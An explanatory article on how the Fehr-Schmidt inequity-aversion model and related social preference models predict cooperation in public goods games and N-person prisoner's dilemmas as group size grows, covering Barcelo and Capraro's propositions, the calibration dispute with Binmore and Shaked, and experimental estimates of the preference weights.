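# Fehr-Schmidt and Charness-Rabin social preferences: what they predict about cooperation as groups grow

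## Two cooperation games and what it means for a group to grow

Fehr-Schmidt and Charness-Rabin preferences are two mathematical models from economics in which people care about others' earnings as well as their own. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model, people dislike unequal payoffs, and dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead. In Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's 2002 model, people put some weight on the group's total earnings and some on the earnings of its worst-off member. Such models are appealing partly because they can account for the persistent laboratory finding that many strangers cooperate in a one-time, anonymous game even though each would earn more by refusing.

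Each person in these models has their own weights, so the models can fit a wide range of behaviour in a group of fixed size. Adding players is a harder test, because each model predicts whether the same people with the same weights should then cooperate more, less or equally. Valerio Capraro's cooperative equilibrium, a rival account with no weights to adjust, also predicts how group size affects cooperation. Comparing the three requires specifying which game people are playing and what changes when more of them join.

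### The public goods game

In a public goods game, N players each receive an endowment y and decide, all at the same time, how much of it to put in a common pool. Every unit in the pool pays an amount γ to every player, whether or not that player contributed. If player i contributes $x_i$, her payoff is

$$y - x_i + \gamma(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_N).$$

The marginal return γ is the amount each player, including the contributor, receives from one contributed unit. It has to lie between 1/N and 1. Above 1, contributors would get back more than they put in, so there would be no dilemma. Below 1/N, the group as a whole would get back less than one unit for each unit contributed, and nobody would have reason to want contributions.

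The numbers here and in later sections come from *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2014), which compares the models and was published in *Scientific Reports* in 2015. Four players have 10 cents each and γ is 0.5. If everyone contributes everything, the pool holds 40 cents and each player ends with 20. If nobody contributes, each ends with 10. A player who keeps her money while the other three contribute everything ends with 25.

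A player who cares only about her own money contributes nothing, because each cent she puts in returns only half a cent to her, whatever the others do. Contributing nothing is her dominant strategy, the choice that pays best regardless of what others choose. When all four players do this, they reach a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only her own choice. It is the game's only Nash equilibrium, since in any other outcome a contributor could earn more by keeping her money. Four self-interested players therefore end with 10 cents each, though they would have had 20 each if all had contributed everything.

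### The N-person prisoner's dilemma

The N-person prisoner's dilemma allows only two choices. A player either does nothing, which counts as defecting, or pays a cost c to create a benefit b, larger than c, that the other N−1 players share equally. The cooperator gets no part of the benefit she creates. If k of the other players cooperate, she earns

$$\frac{bk}{N-1} - c \ \text{ by cooperating, and } \ \frac{bk}{N-1} \ \text{ by defecting.}$$

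A player always earns c more by defecting, so defection is again the dominant strategy and universal defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Yet if everyone cooperates, each player earns b − c, more than the zero each earns when everyone defects.

Barcelo and Capraro set b at 30 cents and c at 10 cents. They also gave each player 10 cents to start with, which raises every payoff by the same amount and doesn't change the incentives. With two players, each gets 30 cents if both cooperate and 10 cents if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 40 cents and the cooperator gets nothing.

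### One description for both games

In both games, a single act of cooperation lowers the cooperator's payoff by a net amount κ and raises each other player's payoff by m.

In the public goods game, with the endowment set to 1, contributing costs 1 and returns γ to the contributor, so κ = 1 − γ. Every other player gets m = γ. The game also permits partial contributions, but payoffs are linear, so giving half the endowment halves both κ and m, and treating the choice as all or nothing loses little. In the prisoner's dilemma, κ = c and m = b/(N−1). Either game is a dilemma when κ is positive and less than (N−1)m, the total given to others.

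These two quantities also determine how much more a defector earns than a cooperator. If K players in the group cooperate, each cooperator receives m from each of the K − 1 other cooperators and pays κ, so she earns m(K−1) − κ on top of her endowment. A defector receives m from each of the K cooperators and pays nothing, so he earns mK on top of his. The difference is κ + m, however many people cooperate.

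The defector's lead is larger than the money he saves by defecting. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, he saves 10 cents but finishes 40 cents ahead, because he also receives 30 cents and the cooperator receives nothing.

Dividing the cost by the lead gives the break-even ratio:

$$h = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + m}.$$

The ratio h is the cost of cooperating for each cent of lead given up. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, h is 10/40, or 0.25, so a player who cooperates with a cooperator pays 25 cents for each dollar of lead she gives up. In the public goods game, κ + m is always 1, so h is 1 − γ. A person who cares only about her own money defects whenever κ is positive, whatever the value of h. The value of h starts to matter once a person minds being ahead of others.

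### What can stay fixed when N rises

Barcelo and Capraro increased the group size from 4 to 40 in the public goods game, keeping γ at 0.5, and from 2 to 11 in the prisoner's dilemma, keeping b and c unchanged. The cooperative equilibrium implies that group size has a weak effect in the public goods game, so they used a very large group. It implies that cooperation declines steeply with group size in the prisoner's dilemma, so they started with the smallest possible group. Eleven was convenient because 30 cents divides evenly among ten people. All amounts below are in cents and include the 10-cent endowment.

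| Game | N | Each player's payoff if all cooperate | Payoff of a lone defector | Payoff of each cooperator beside him | Cost κ | Gift to each other player m | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Public goods | 40 | 200 | 205 | 195 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 0.25 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 11 | 30 | 40 | 27 | 10 | 3 | 0.77 |

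In the public goods game, the cost of contributing, a defector's lead and h are the same at both group sizes, but a contribution produces more in the larger group. Ten cents in the pool produce 20 cents in total for a group of four and 200 cents for a group of forty, because each new member receives γ cents per cent contributed without reducing what the others receive.

The prisoner's dilemma changes in the opposite way. A cooperator still turns 10 cents into 30 for the others, and the payoffs from universal cooperation and from defecting alone are the same at both group sizes. But the 30 cents are now split among ten people, who get 3 cents each. The lone defector's lead shrinks from 40 cents to 13, while cooperating instead would still cost the defector 10 cents, so h triples.

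A group therefore cannot grow with everything else held constant. In the public goods game, the total return on a contributed unit, which Shank, Kashima and colleagues call the multiplier in *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, equals γN. An experimenter who adds players can hold γ constant and let the multiplier rise, or hold the multiplier constant and let γ fall, but not both. Going from two players to five with γ at 0.6 raises the multiplier from 1.2 to 3, whereas keeping the multiplier at 1.2 lowers γ to 0.24. Several experiments discussed in a later section depend on this choice. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, made much the same distinction between a "pure numbers" effect, with γ constant, and a crowding effect, in which γ falls as people join.

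How the multiplier changes with group size matters more than which of the two games people play. If the multiplier of a public goods game stays at 2, γ falls from 0.5 with four players to 0.05 with forty, and h rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The prisoner's dilemma follows the same pattern, and Barcelo and Capraro call the constant-multiplier game essentially equivalent to it. The multiplier can also grow with N, but more slowly than in proportion. Barcelo and Capraro expect cooperation to rise with N when the multiplier grows in proportion and to fall when it stays constant, so they infer that the effect must change sign somewhere in between, but they leave open where.

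### An older dispute about large groups

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, but a thousand people cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists this passage among similar remarks from Plato to Pareto, which the economist Mancur Olson later turned into a general theory.

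Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that a member will buy a shared good by herself if her share of the group's total gain exceeds the good's whole cost, and the others will then enjoy it for free. As the group grows, each member's share shrinks, until no one's exceeds the cost. Larger groups also cost more to organise, and a handful of members are less likely to have enough at stake to strike a bargain among themselves. Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests."

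The argument depends on how the benefit changes when people join. Olson distinguished "exclusive" goods, where the benefit is fixed in amount and one member's gain is another's loss, from "inclusive" goods, whose supply expands with the group. A high price that firms maintain by restricting output is exclusive, because a sale by one firm is lost to another. A tax cut won by lobbying is inclusive. Chamberlin (1974) used Olson's framework in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size* to show that the total amount provided falls with group size for exclusive goods but rises for inclusive ones. This refutes Olson's claim about the absolute amount. His other claim, that larger groups fall further short of the amount that would be best for them, can still hold, because the best amount rises too.

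The sociologists Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), went further and asked whether the cost of a good rises with the number of people who share it. Their example of a good whose cost does rise is a department's stock of public computer terminals. One 500-dollar terminal meets a tenth of the need in a department of ten and a hundredth in a department of a hundred. Buying one therefore makes sense for a professor only if they value full access at more than 5,000 dollars in the smaller department, or more than 50,000 dollars in the larger one.

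A fixed-cost good reverses the result. Suppose a network connection costs the same for any computer centre, and one user in a hundred is willing and able to pay for it alone. A centre with ten users has about a 10 percent chance of getting a connection. With a hundred users the chance is about 60 percent, and with a thousand a connection is close to certain.

A public goods game with γ fixed resembles the network connection, because a contribution is worth as much to each player however many others there are. The prisoner's dilemma with b fixed is closer to the terminals. But Olson and his critics were reasoning about people who might gain, in their own terms, by paying for the good themselves, and whether such a person exists depends on N. In these two games no such person exists, because κ is positive at every size. Self-interested players would not cooperate in a group of four or a group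 of forty, so if cooperation does change with group size here, the cause must be some motive other than the player's own money.

*The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, by Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, recasts Olson's argument as a public goods game. In their reading, the obstacle to cooperation is the tiny marginal return, γ, that usually comes with a large group, more than the number of people itself. Experiments with small groups cannot reproduce such a low return because γ must exceed 1/N. A four-player game needs γ above 0.25, while a hundred-player game can use 0.02.

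### Willingness and equilibrium

A social preference model's predictions about what a person is willing to do can differ from its predictions about what a group ends up doing. Barcelo and Capraro tested the Fehr-Schmidt model on willingness. For a group in which everyone cooperates, they calculated the share of people who would not gain utility by defecting alone. They counted the model as predicting more cooperation in larger groups if that share rose with group size. The test is easy to compute and requires no assumption about what players expect of one another, because it stipulates that everyone else cooperates.

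Real groups contain people who defect whatever the others do, and a player who would cooperate among cooperators may refuse if she expects defectors in her group. In the four-player public goods game, one free rider finishes with 25 cents and the three contributors with 15 each. Whether the three would still contribute, knowing this, depends on how much they mind being behind. The test in which everyone else cooperates leaves this out, because the player being tested is never behind. Predicting whether they would contribute takes an equilibrium analysis, in which each player's choice is best given what the others actually do.

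As a group grows, it becomes more likely to include free riders, but each one matters less. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 70 percent of people would cooperate if all others did, at any N, and that groups form at random. The chance that a group consists entirely of such people is then about one in four for a group of four and less than one in a million for a group of forty. A single free rider is a third of the other players a cooperator faces in a group of four, and one thirty-ninth of them in a group of forty. The relevant quantity for a willing cooperator is the free-rider share f, the fraction of the other N − 1 players who do not cooperate. In small groups f varies widely from one group to the next, and in large ones it is usually close to the share of free riders in the population, here 30 percent.

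## The Fehr-Schmidt model and its prediction when everyone else cooperates

In the Fehr-Schmidt model, a person whose groupmates all cooperate will cooperate too if she dislikes being ahead of them strongly enough. The break-even ratio h determines how strong that dislike must be. In the prisoner's dilemma, h rises with group size, so the model predicts that people are less willing to cooperate in larger groups. In a public goods game with a fixed marginal return, h doesn't change with group size, so the model predicts that people are equally willing to cooperate in groups of any size.

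### The utility function

*A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) offers a single explanation for evidence that seems to conflict. People bargaining in pairs often refuse very unequal deals, and many will pay to punish free riders. Yet in competitive markets, and in the last round of public goods games without punishment, most people act as if they cared only about their own money. Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people are selfish and others dislike inequality, and that the rules of a game determine which type shapes the outcome.

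They wrote player i's utility from the payoffs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ as

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j, 0).$$

The first term is the player's own payoff. The α term adds up the amounts by which other players are ahead of her, and anyone who is level or behind adds zero. The β term adds up the amounts by which she is ahead of others. For a purely selfish player, α and β are both zero.

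In the four-player public goods game, a lone free rider gets 25 cents, 10 more than each of the three contributors, so his utility is 25 − 10β. Each contributor gets 10 cents less than the free rider and the same as the other two contributors, so her utility is 15 − 10α/3.

The comparisons are self-centred, meaning that a player minds the gaps between her own payoff and others' payoffs but not the gaps among the others. Fehr and Schmidt treated everyone in the experiment as the comparison group and equal payoffs as the fair outcome, because subjects enter the laboratory as equals, know nothing about one another and get their roles at random. They accepted that people outside the laboratory may compare themselves with a narrower group, such as colleagues in the same firm.

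Fehr and Schmidt also required that β be at least 0, less than 1, and no greater than α. The last restriction means that people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead by the same amount. Their evidence for it was a 1989 study in which Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman asked people to rank ways of dividing money between themselves and someone else. People ranked an outcome much lower if the other person earned more. Many also ranked it lower if they earned more themselves, but the effect was weaker.

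The model assumes that β is not negative, which excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believed that such people exist, but argued that they barely affect the results in the games they studied. In a public goods game, for instance, someone with a negative β contributes nothing, just like someone whose β is zero.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is less than 1 because they thought it very implausible that people would throw money away to reduce their own lead. Suppose one of two players is ahead by at least two dollars. If he gives the other player a dollar, the gap closes by two dollars, so at β = 0.5 he is indifferent between keeping the dollar and giving it away. If he burns the dollar instead, the gap closes by only one dollar, so he would be willing to burn it only if β is 1 or more.

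Fehr and Schmidt saw no reason to cap α, which measures how much a player dislikes being behind. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so takes at least (1 + α)/α dollars from the person ahead. That is $1.25 when α is 4 and $3 when α is 0.5. Some people reject nearly equal offers in bargaining experiments, which requires an α of about 4.

Finally, the division by N − 1 makes both inequality terms averages. Fehr and Schmidt included it so that the weight of inequality relative to a player's own payoff would not depend on the number of players. The model's predictions for large groups depend on this division.

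### The threshold for cooperating

Let π be the payoff that each player receives when everyone cooperates. Payoffs are then equal, both inequality terms vanish, and each player's utility is π. A player who defects alone earns π + κ and finishes κ + m ahead of each of the others, so her average lead is κ + m at any group size. Her utility from defecting alone is

$$\pi + \kappa - \beta(\kappa + m).$$

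Cooperating is at least as good if β(κ + m) ≥ κ, which is the same as

$$\beta \geq \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + m} = h.$$

The weight α doesn't appear, because someone who defects alone is never behind. Group size matters only if it changes h.

In the public goods game, h is 1 − γ, so a person contributes if β ≥ 1 − γ. With γ at 0.5, she needs a β of at least 0.5, whether the group has four members or forty. Proposition 2 of Barcelo and Capraro states this result generally. With γ fixed, the share of people who would not gain by defecting alone does not depend on N.

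In the prisoner's dilemma the condition is

$$\beta \geq \frac{c}{c + b/(N-1)}.$$

With the same stakes as before, the threshold is 0.25 for two players and 0.77 for eleven, and it approaches 1 as the group grows. In a large group, a lone defector barely harms any one person, so his lead shrinks towards the 10 cents he saved. By cooperating, he would give up almost a full cent for each cent of lead he removed. Therefore, as Proposition 1 of Barcelo and Capraro states, if b and c are fixed, the share of willing cooperators falls as N rises.

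Solving the condition for N gives the largest group in which a particular person would still cooperate:

$$N \leq 1 + \frac{b}{c}\cdot\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

At these stakes, someone with β = 0.25 cooperates only in a pair, someone with β = 0.6 cooperates in groups of up to five, and someone with β = 0.9 cooperates in groups of up to 28.

The printed proof of Proposition 1 contains a slip. Barcelo and Capraro correctly begin by writing the lone defector's utility as b minus β times his lead, and the lead is b/(N−1) + c. In the next line they divide both parts of the lead by N − 1, although only b is shared among the other players. The line should read

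$$U(D, C, \dots, C) = b - \frac{b\beta}{N-1} - c\beta.$$

Cooperating yields b − c, so defecting is better if

$$c(1-\beta) > \frac{b\beta}{N-1}.$$

The right side shrinks towards zero as N grows. If β is less than 1, the left side is a fixed positive number, so everyone with such a β defects once the group is large enough, and the proposition still holds. But the proof now needs β < 1, which Fehr and Schmidt assume. Barcelo and Capraro require only that β lie between 0 and α. A person with a β of 1 or more would cooperate among cooperators at every group size.

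The misprint also exaggerates how quickly cooperation should collapse. At these stakes, it would make the threshold (N − 1)/4, which reaches 1 in a group of five, where the correct value is 0.57.

Because utility is linear, a person above the threshold in the public goods game contributes her whole endowment when the others do, and a person below it contributes nothing. Linearity also affects the prediction for the dictator game, where one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. The model predicts that a dictator gives either nothing or half, but in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60 percent gave something in between. To address this, they let the dislike of being ahead vary with the size of the lead. That change would not affect the public goods result. With γ fixed, a lone defector is ahead of every other player by the same amount at any group size, so the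 average discomfort is also the same, whatever curve relates discomfort to the lead.

### How many people pass

Predicting the rate of cooperation from the thresholds requires knowing how β varies among people. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 percent of people have β = 0, 30 percent have β = 0.25 and 40 percent have β = 0.6. In the public goods game with γ = 0.5, 40 percent therefore meet the threshold for cooperating at any N, but the result is quite different in the prisoner's dilemma.

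| Players in the prisoner's dilemma | Threshold h | Share of the assumed population with β ≥ h |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.57 | 40% |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0% |
| 11 | 0.77 | 0% |

The 70 percent in the top row includes people with β = 0.25, who are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Barcelo and Capraro count them as willing to cooperate. Without the indifferent people, the share is 40 percent.

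Fehr and Schmidt inferred this population from ultimatum games. In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share s of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum accordingly, and if she refuses, both get nothing. A responder offered less than half gains s but falls 1 − 2s behind, so she accepts if s − α(1 − 2s) is at least zero. Her smallest acceptable offer is therefore

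$$s = \frac{\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}.$$

Each responder's refusals therefore reveal her α. Some people turn down offers very close to half, so Fehr and Schmidt gave 10 percent of the population an α of 4, which implies refusing anything below 4/9. They gave 30 percent an α of 1, which lowers the minimum acceptable offer to 1/3, and another 30 percent an α of 0.5, which lowers it to 1/4. The remaining 30 percent accept any positive offer and have an α of 0.

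Fehr and Schmidt inferred β less directly, from proposers' offers. A proposer with β above 0.5 would rather share than keep the money, so he offers half. One with a lower β would like to keep more but might be refused. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that proposers know how α is distributed and take the odds of refusal into account. An entirely selfish proposer then does best by offering a third, which 90 percent of responders accept. A proposer with β between 0.235 and 0.5 prefers the safer offer of 4/9. In experiments, roughly 40 percent of proposers offered half, 30 percent offered between 0.4 and 0.5, and 30 percent offered less. Fehr and Schmidt used these percentages as the shares of people with high, middling and low β.

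The ultimatum offers show only which of three wide intervals a person's β falls in, and Fehr and Schmidt chose one value to stand for each interval. The public goods prediction at γ = 0.5 holds for any other choice within the intervals, because its threshold falls on the boundary between two of them. The predictions for the prisoner's dilemma are much more sensitive to the choice. If the top group had β = 0.8 instead of 0.6, 40 percent of people would still cooperate in a group of eleven. If the middle group had β = 0.24, only 40 percent would cooperate in a pair. Both values of β fit the ultimatum offers as well as the ones Fehr and Schmidt chose.

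### The dispute over the calibration

Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked (2010), in *Experimental Economics*, sharply criticised this procedure and used the literature on inequity aversion as a case study of why the field should tighten its standards. They objected that the ultimatum data are consistent with more than one distribution of α and β, and that Fehr and Schmidt changed the distribution when they analysed later experiments. They argued that a theory has not passed a test on new data if its parameters were adjusted for those data.

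In *On Inequity Aversion* (2009), a reply printed alongside the critique in 2010, Fehr and Schmidt denied having claimed that the distribution was unique. They said they had chosen one consistent with the ultimatum evidence and had called their check against other games "rather crude" from the start. They were willing to call it a "parameterization" rather than a "calibration" if their critics preferred.

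They admitted that they had changed the distribution and defended this as a simplification. Three later papers on employment and other contracts involved games with several stages and incomplete information. Solving these games with four types of player was very tedious, and even with two types each paper needed an appendix of 10 to 20 pages. In all three papers, they therefore assumed that 60 percent of people were selfish and 40 percent had α = 2 and β = 0.6.

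When everyone else cooperates, the simplified population gives the same predictions as the original, with one exception. The share willing to cooperate in a two-player prisoner's dilemma drops from 70 percent to 40, because the simplification makes people with β = 0.25 selfish. The model then predicts no change between a pair and a group of five. An adjustment that seems harmless in one application can remove most of an effect in another, which is a good reason to take the critics' complaint seriously.

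Binmore and Shaked also argued that if the share of people making selfish choices at one stage of a game is not 60 percent, the theory has failed and should not be used to explain the later stages. Fehr and Schmidt answered that any theory of social behaviour fails a test that strict, and that a model can be useful if it gets averages and broad patterns right. In one of their contract experiments, the average effort was 5.2, close to the 5.4 they had predicted, but the average bonus was 10.4 against a predicted 6.2. Many of the people paying bonuses chose amounts between the selfish and the equalising choice, or changed their behaviour from round to round.

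Binmore and Shaked, in a rejoinder also titled *Experimental Economics*, said that the reply had not challenged any of their factual claims and asked whether it was scientific to proceed in this way. They also pointed out that somewhat fewer than half of inexperienced subjects defect in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but around 90 percent do after about ten trials. Fehr and Schmidt fitted their model to final rounds wherever they could, and conceded that it cannot explain how play changes over time. Barcelo and Capraro's participants made one decision each, in a game they had never played, so a population chosen to match experienced players may not represent them.

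Fehr and Schmidt disagreed with their critics less about the ordinary public goods game than the tone of the debate implied. According to Fehr and Schmidt, the critics accepted that inequity aversion does no worse there than the assumption that everyone maximises money.

### Testing the same people in four games

None of this affects the rule β ≥ h, which holds for any population. To test the rule, an experimenter must measure a person's β in one game and check whether it predicts her choice in another. Fehr and Schmidt called for such experiments in 1999, with the same subjects playing several games.

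Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, ran an experiment at Royal Holloway. Their 72 subjects each played four two-player games once, learned nothing about other people's choices until the end, and were paid for one game drawn at random. Eleven subjects' choices did not reveal a unique value of α or β, which left 61.

Blanco and colleagues estimated each subject's α from the smallest offer she would accept in an ultimatum game over £20. They estimated β from a modified dictator game, because ultimatum offers depend on what proposers believe about responders. Each subject chose 21 times between taking £20 while the other person got nothing and an equal outcome, which ranged from £0 each to £20 each. Someone who switches to the equal outcome at £10 each gives up £10 to remove a lead of £20, so her β is 0.5.

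The values of α closely matched the distribution Fehr and Schmidt assumed. The match was worse for β, with 56 percent of subjects at 0.5 or more instead of the assumed 40 percent, and only 15 percent in the middle interval instead of 30 percent. The model assumes that β is no larger than α, but 23 of the 61 subjects had a larger β, and the two weights were uncorrelated. Seven subjects had a β above 0.83, enough to cooperate in Barcelo and Capraro's eleven-player prisoner's dilemma. Two of the seven preferred £0 each to £20 for themselves and nothing for the other person. This implies a β of at least 1, so the conclusion of Proposition 1 fails for them.

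One of the other games was a prisoner's dilemma in which the players moved one after the other. Both got £14 if both cooperated and £10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got £17 and the cooperator £7. A second mover who knows that the first has cooperated faces the situation the rule describes, and she doesn't have to guess what the other player will do. Defecting gains her £3 and puts her £10 ahead, so h is 0.3.

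By that rule, the 41 subjects with β above 0.3 should have cooperated and the other 20 should have defected. Only 23 of the 61 cooperated, a rate of 38 percent rather than the predicted 67 percent. The model did somewhat better at predicting which subjects would cooperate. Of the 41 with a high β, 19 cooperated, compared with 4 of the 20 with a low β, a difference just short of significance at the 5 percent level (p = 0.055). The correlation between β and cooperation was clearer, at 0.34.

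The pattern reversed in the fourth game, a public goods game with two players, £10 each and γ at 0.7, so h was again 0.3. Seventeen subjects contributed nothing, close to the 20 whose β was so low that they should have contributed nothing whatever they believed. But only 7 of those 17 were among the 20. The other 13 of the 20 contributed something, as did 31 of the 41 subjects with higher β. Among those 41, β had no significant correlation with the size of the contribution.

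Ultimatum offers also fit the model better in aggregate than person by person. Subjects made 29 equal offers, near the model's minimum of 33, but only 18 of the 33 people with β above 0.5 made one. Blanco and colleagues concluded that inequity aversion can track several different motives across games, including reciprocity (returning kindness for kindness), but that a person who has one of these motives strongly need not have the others. Individuals' choices were still related across games. A second mover's willingness to answer cooperation with cooperation correlated at 0.41 with her public goods contribution and at 0.49 with her ultimatum offer, both stronger than the corresponding correlations for β.

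This undermines attempts to forecast what a person will do in a group from her measured β. It is less of a problem for forecasting the share of people who cooperate, which is all the group-size predictions require, although the sequential prisoner's dilemma shows that such a forecast can also be far off. Every game had two players, so the experiment could not show whether the share changes with N as the model predicts.

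### Newer estimates of α and β

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates of the two weights from 40 articles that appeared between 1999 and 2022. They estimated the average α at 0.467, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642. They estimated the average β at 0.331, with the same probability that the true value lies between 0.266 and 0.396. Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population has an average α of 0.85 and an average β of 0.315. The meta-analysis therefore supports their average β, the weight that decides whether a person cooperates when everyone else does, but its average α is roughly half theirs.

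It gives less support to the restrictions on the weights. About 40 percent of the α estimates were zero or negative, which implies that people do not mind being behind or even like it. Of the 140 pairs in which both estimates came from the same study, α exceeded β in only 57, and the two were uncorrelated, as Blanco and colleagues had found in their own sample. Correcting for possible publication bias changed the averages to 0.340 for α and 0.400 for β, which reverses their order, although Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence of such bias.

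A person with the average β of 0.331 would contribute to a public good at any group size if γ were at least 0.67, but would not contribute at γ = 0.5. In Barcelo and Capraro's prisoner's dilemma, the same person would cooperate in a pair but not in a group of three, where the threshold is 0.4. The same is true for any β from 0.266 to 0.396. However, the average does not determine what share of people pass a threshold. If half the population had a β of zero and half had 0.66, the average would be almost the same, but 50 percent would contribute at γ = 0.5.

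Nunnari and Pozzi found wide variation between studies and individuals, so the shape of the distribution remains uncertain. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews what is known about that distribution in the broader population, and in Fehr's earlier version of the survey, purely self-interested people are a minority. That is more consistent with the 30 percent figure from 1999 than with the 60 percent in the later contract papers.

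Nunnari and Pozzi report lower estimates of β from strategic games, in which players' choices affect one another, than from individual decisions. Blanco and colleagues measured β in an individual decision and then overpredicted cooperation in a game, as one would expect if the difference is real. Using β from dictator-style choices will therefore probably overstate how many people are willing to cooperate in a social dilemma, in both small and large groups.

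## Free riders, beliefs and punishment in the Fehr-Schmidt model

The rule β ≥ h applies to a person whose groupmates all cooperate. If some of them defect, cooperating leaves her behind the defectors, and α, her dislike of being behind, gives her a reason to stop. A few free riders can then end cooperation for everyone. So group size can matter even in a public goods game with a fixed marginal return, depending on what players know about one another.

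### How many free riders a cooperator tolerates

Suppose a fraction f of the other N−1 players defect. A cooperator is level with the other cooperators and κ + m behind each defector, so inequality costs her αf(κ + m). If she defects instead, she saves κ and is level with the other defectors, but she is κ + m ahead of each cooperator, which costs her β(1−f)(κ + m). Cooperating is at least as good if

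$$\beta(1-f)(\kappa+m) - \alpha f(\kappa+m) \geq \kappa.$$

Dividing by κ + m and rearranging gives a limit on the free-rider share:

$$f \leq \frac{\beta - h}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

When f is zero, this is the earlier rule. Each free rider weakens the case for cooperating because there is one fewer person she would feel bad about out-earning and one more who out-earns her.

In the four-player public goods game, the more common of the two profiles among fair-minded people in the assumed population is α = 1 and β = 0.6. Suppose a player with this profile faces one free rider and two contributors. If she contributes, she gets 15 cents and is 10 cents behind one of the three others, so her utility is about 11.7. If she keeps her money, she gets 20 cents and is 10 cents ahead of two of them, so her utility is 16. She would therefore keep her money, although she would have contributed if all three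 others had.

In the public goods game h is 1 − γ, and the limit becomes the condition in Proposition 4 of Fehr and Schmidt. The proposition has three parts:

- A player with β below 1 − γ contributes nothing, whatever the others do.
- If the number of such players exceeds γ(N−1)/2, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody contributes.
- If the number is small enough that every other player's limit exceeds the resulting f, there are also equilibria in which all those other players contribute the same amount and only the free riders contribute nothing.

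The common amount in the last case can be anything up to the whole endowment. The condition therefore makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it, and universal defection is still an equilibrium in every group.

No player tolerates more than a share γ/2 of the others free riding. Since α is at least β, a player's limit is at most (γ + β − 1)/(2β), which is below γ/2 whenever β is less than 1. At γ = 0.5, nobody tolerates more than a quarter of the others free riding, so one free rider in a group of four, who is a third of the others, is too many.

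Most people's limits are far lower than the ceiling. With γ = 0.5, β = 0.6 and α = 1, the limit is 0.1/1.6, or 6.25 percent, which is one free rider among sixteen others. With α = 4 it is about 2.2 percent, or one among forty-six. Raising the marginal return γ to 0.75 increases the limit for the player with α = 1 to almost 22 percent.

Because people differ in how much free riding they tolerate, one refusal to contribute can cause others. A group of twenty with γ = 0.5 might have one selfish player, one person with α = 4 and β = 0.6, and eighteen people with α = 1 and β = 0.6. The selfish player makes up 5.3 percent of everyone else's groupmates. The eighteen would still contribute at that share, but the person with α = 4 would not. Once she contributes nothing, two of the nineteen groupmates each of the eighteen faces are defecting, or 10.5 percent, so the eighteen stop as well. The only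 equilibrium is zero contributions, even though nineteen of the twenty would have cooperated in a group of people like themselves.

### When players know who is in the group

Proposition 4 assumes that all players know each other's preferences. To estimate how often cooperation would be possible, Fehr and Schmidt drew groups at random from their assumed population, in which 40 percent of people have β = 0.6 and the rest have a β too low to contribute at γ = 0.5. A group of four can sustain cooperation only if all four members come from that 40 percent, and the probability of this is 0.4⁴, or 2.56 percent. They therefore predicted that almost everyone would defect. In the dozen sets of results they compared with this prediction, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the final round. They considered the model consistent with most individual choices and suggested that randomness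 in decisions might explain much of the rest.

Fehr and Schmidt did not extend that calculation to other group sizes, but the extension follows directly from their condition. In a group of ten, one free rider is 11 percent of any other member's groupmates, still above the limit, so all ten members must be willing. The probability of that is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01 percent. Much larger groups can tolerate a few free riders, but 60 percent of this population are free riders, so the chance of drawing a group with few enough of them quickly approaches zero as groups grow.

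In equilibrium, the model therefore predicts less cooperation in larger public goods groups, even with γ fixed. Barcelo and Capraro's Proposition 2 derives no effect of group size from the same utility function, but it assumes that everyone else cooperates. These predictions are hard to tell apart with this population because most experiments could not detect a fall from 2.56 percent to nearly zero.

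If free riders are rare, the effect is much larger and does not always go in the same direction. Suppose γ = 0.5 and everyone who isn't a free rider has α = 1 and β = 0.6. The table gives the share of randomly drawn groups in which cooperation is possible.

| N | Free riders a group can tolerate | 5% of people are free riders | 10% of people are free riders | Fehr and Schmidt's population (60%) |
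|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 81% | 66% | 2.56% |
| 10 | 0 | 60% | 35% | 0.01% |
| 40 | 2 | 68% | 22% | practically 0 |
| 400 | 24 | 85% | under 1% | practically 0 |

With 5 percent free riders, the share of cooperative groups falls and then recovers. In groups of up to sixteen players, a single free rider prevents cooperation, and each added member may be one, so the share drops to 44 percent. At seventeen players, one free rider is a sixteenth of the others, the most the rest will accept, and the share jumps to 79 percent. It keeps falling and jumping like this, but by smaller amounts as f settles near the population's 5 percent. Since 5 percent is below the 6.25 percent limit, nearly every group can cooperate once N is large enough. With 10 percent free riders, f settles above the limit and nearly every large group fails to cooperate.

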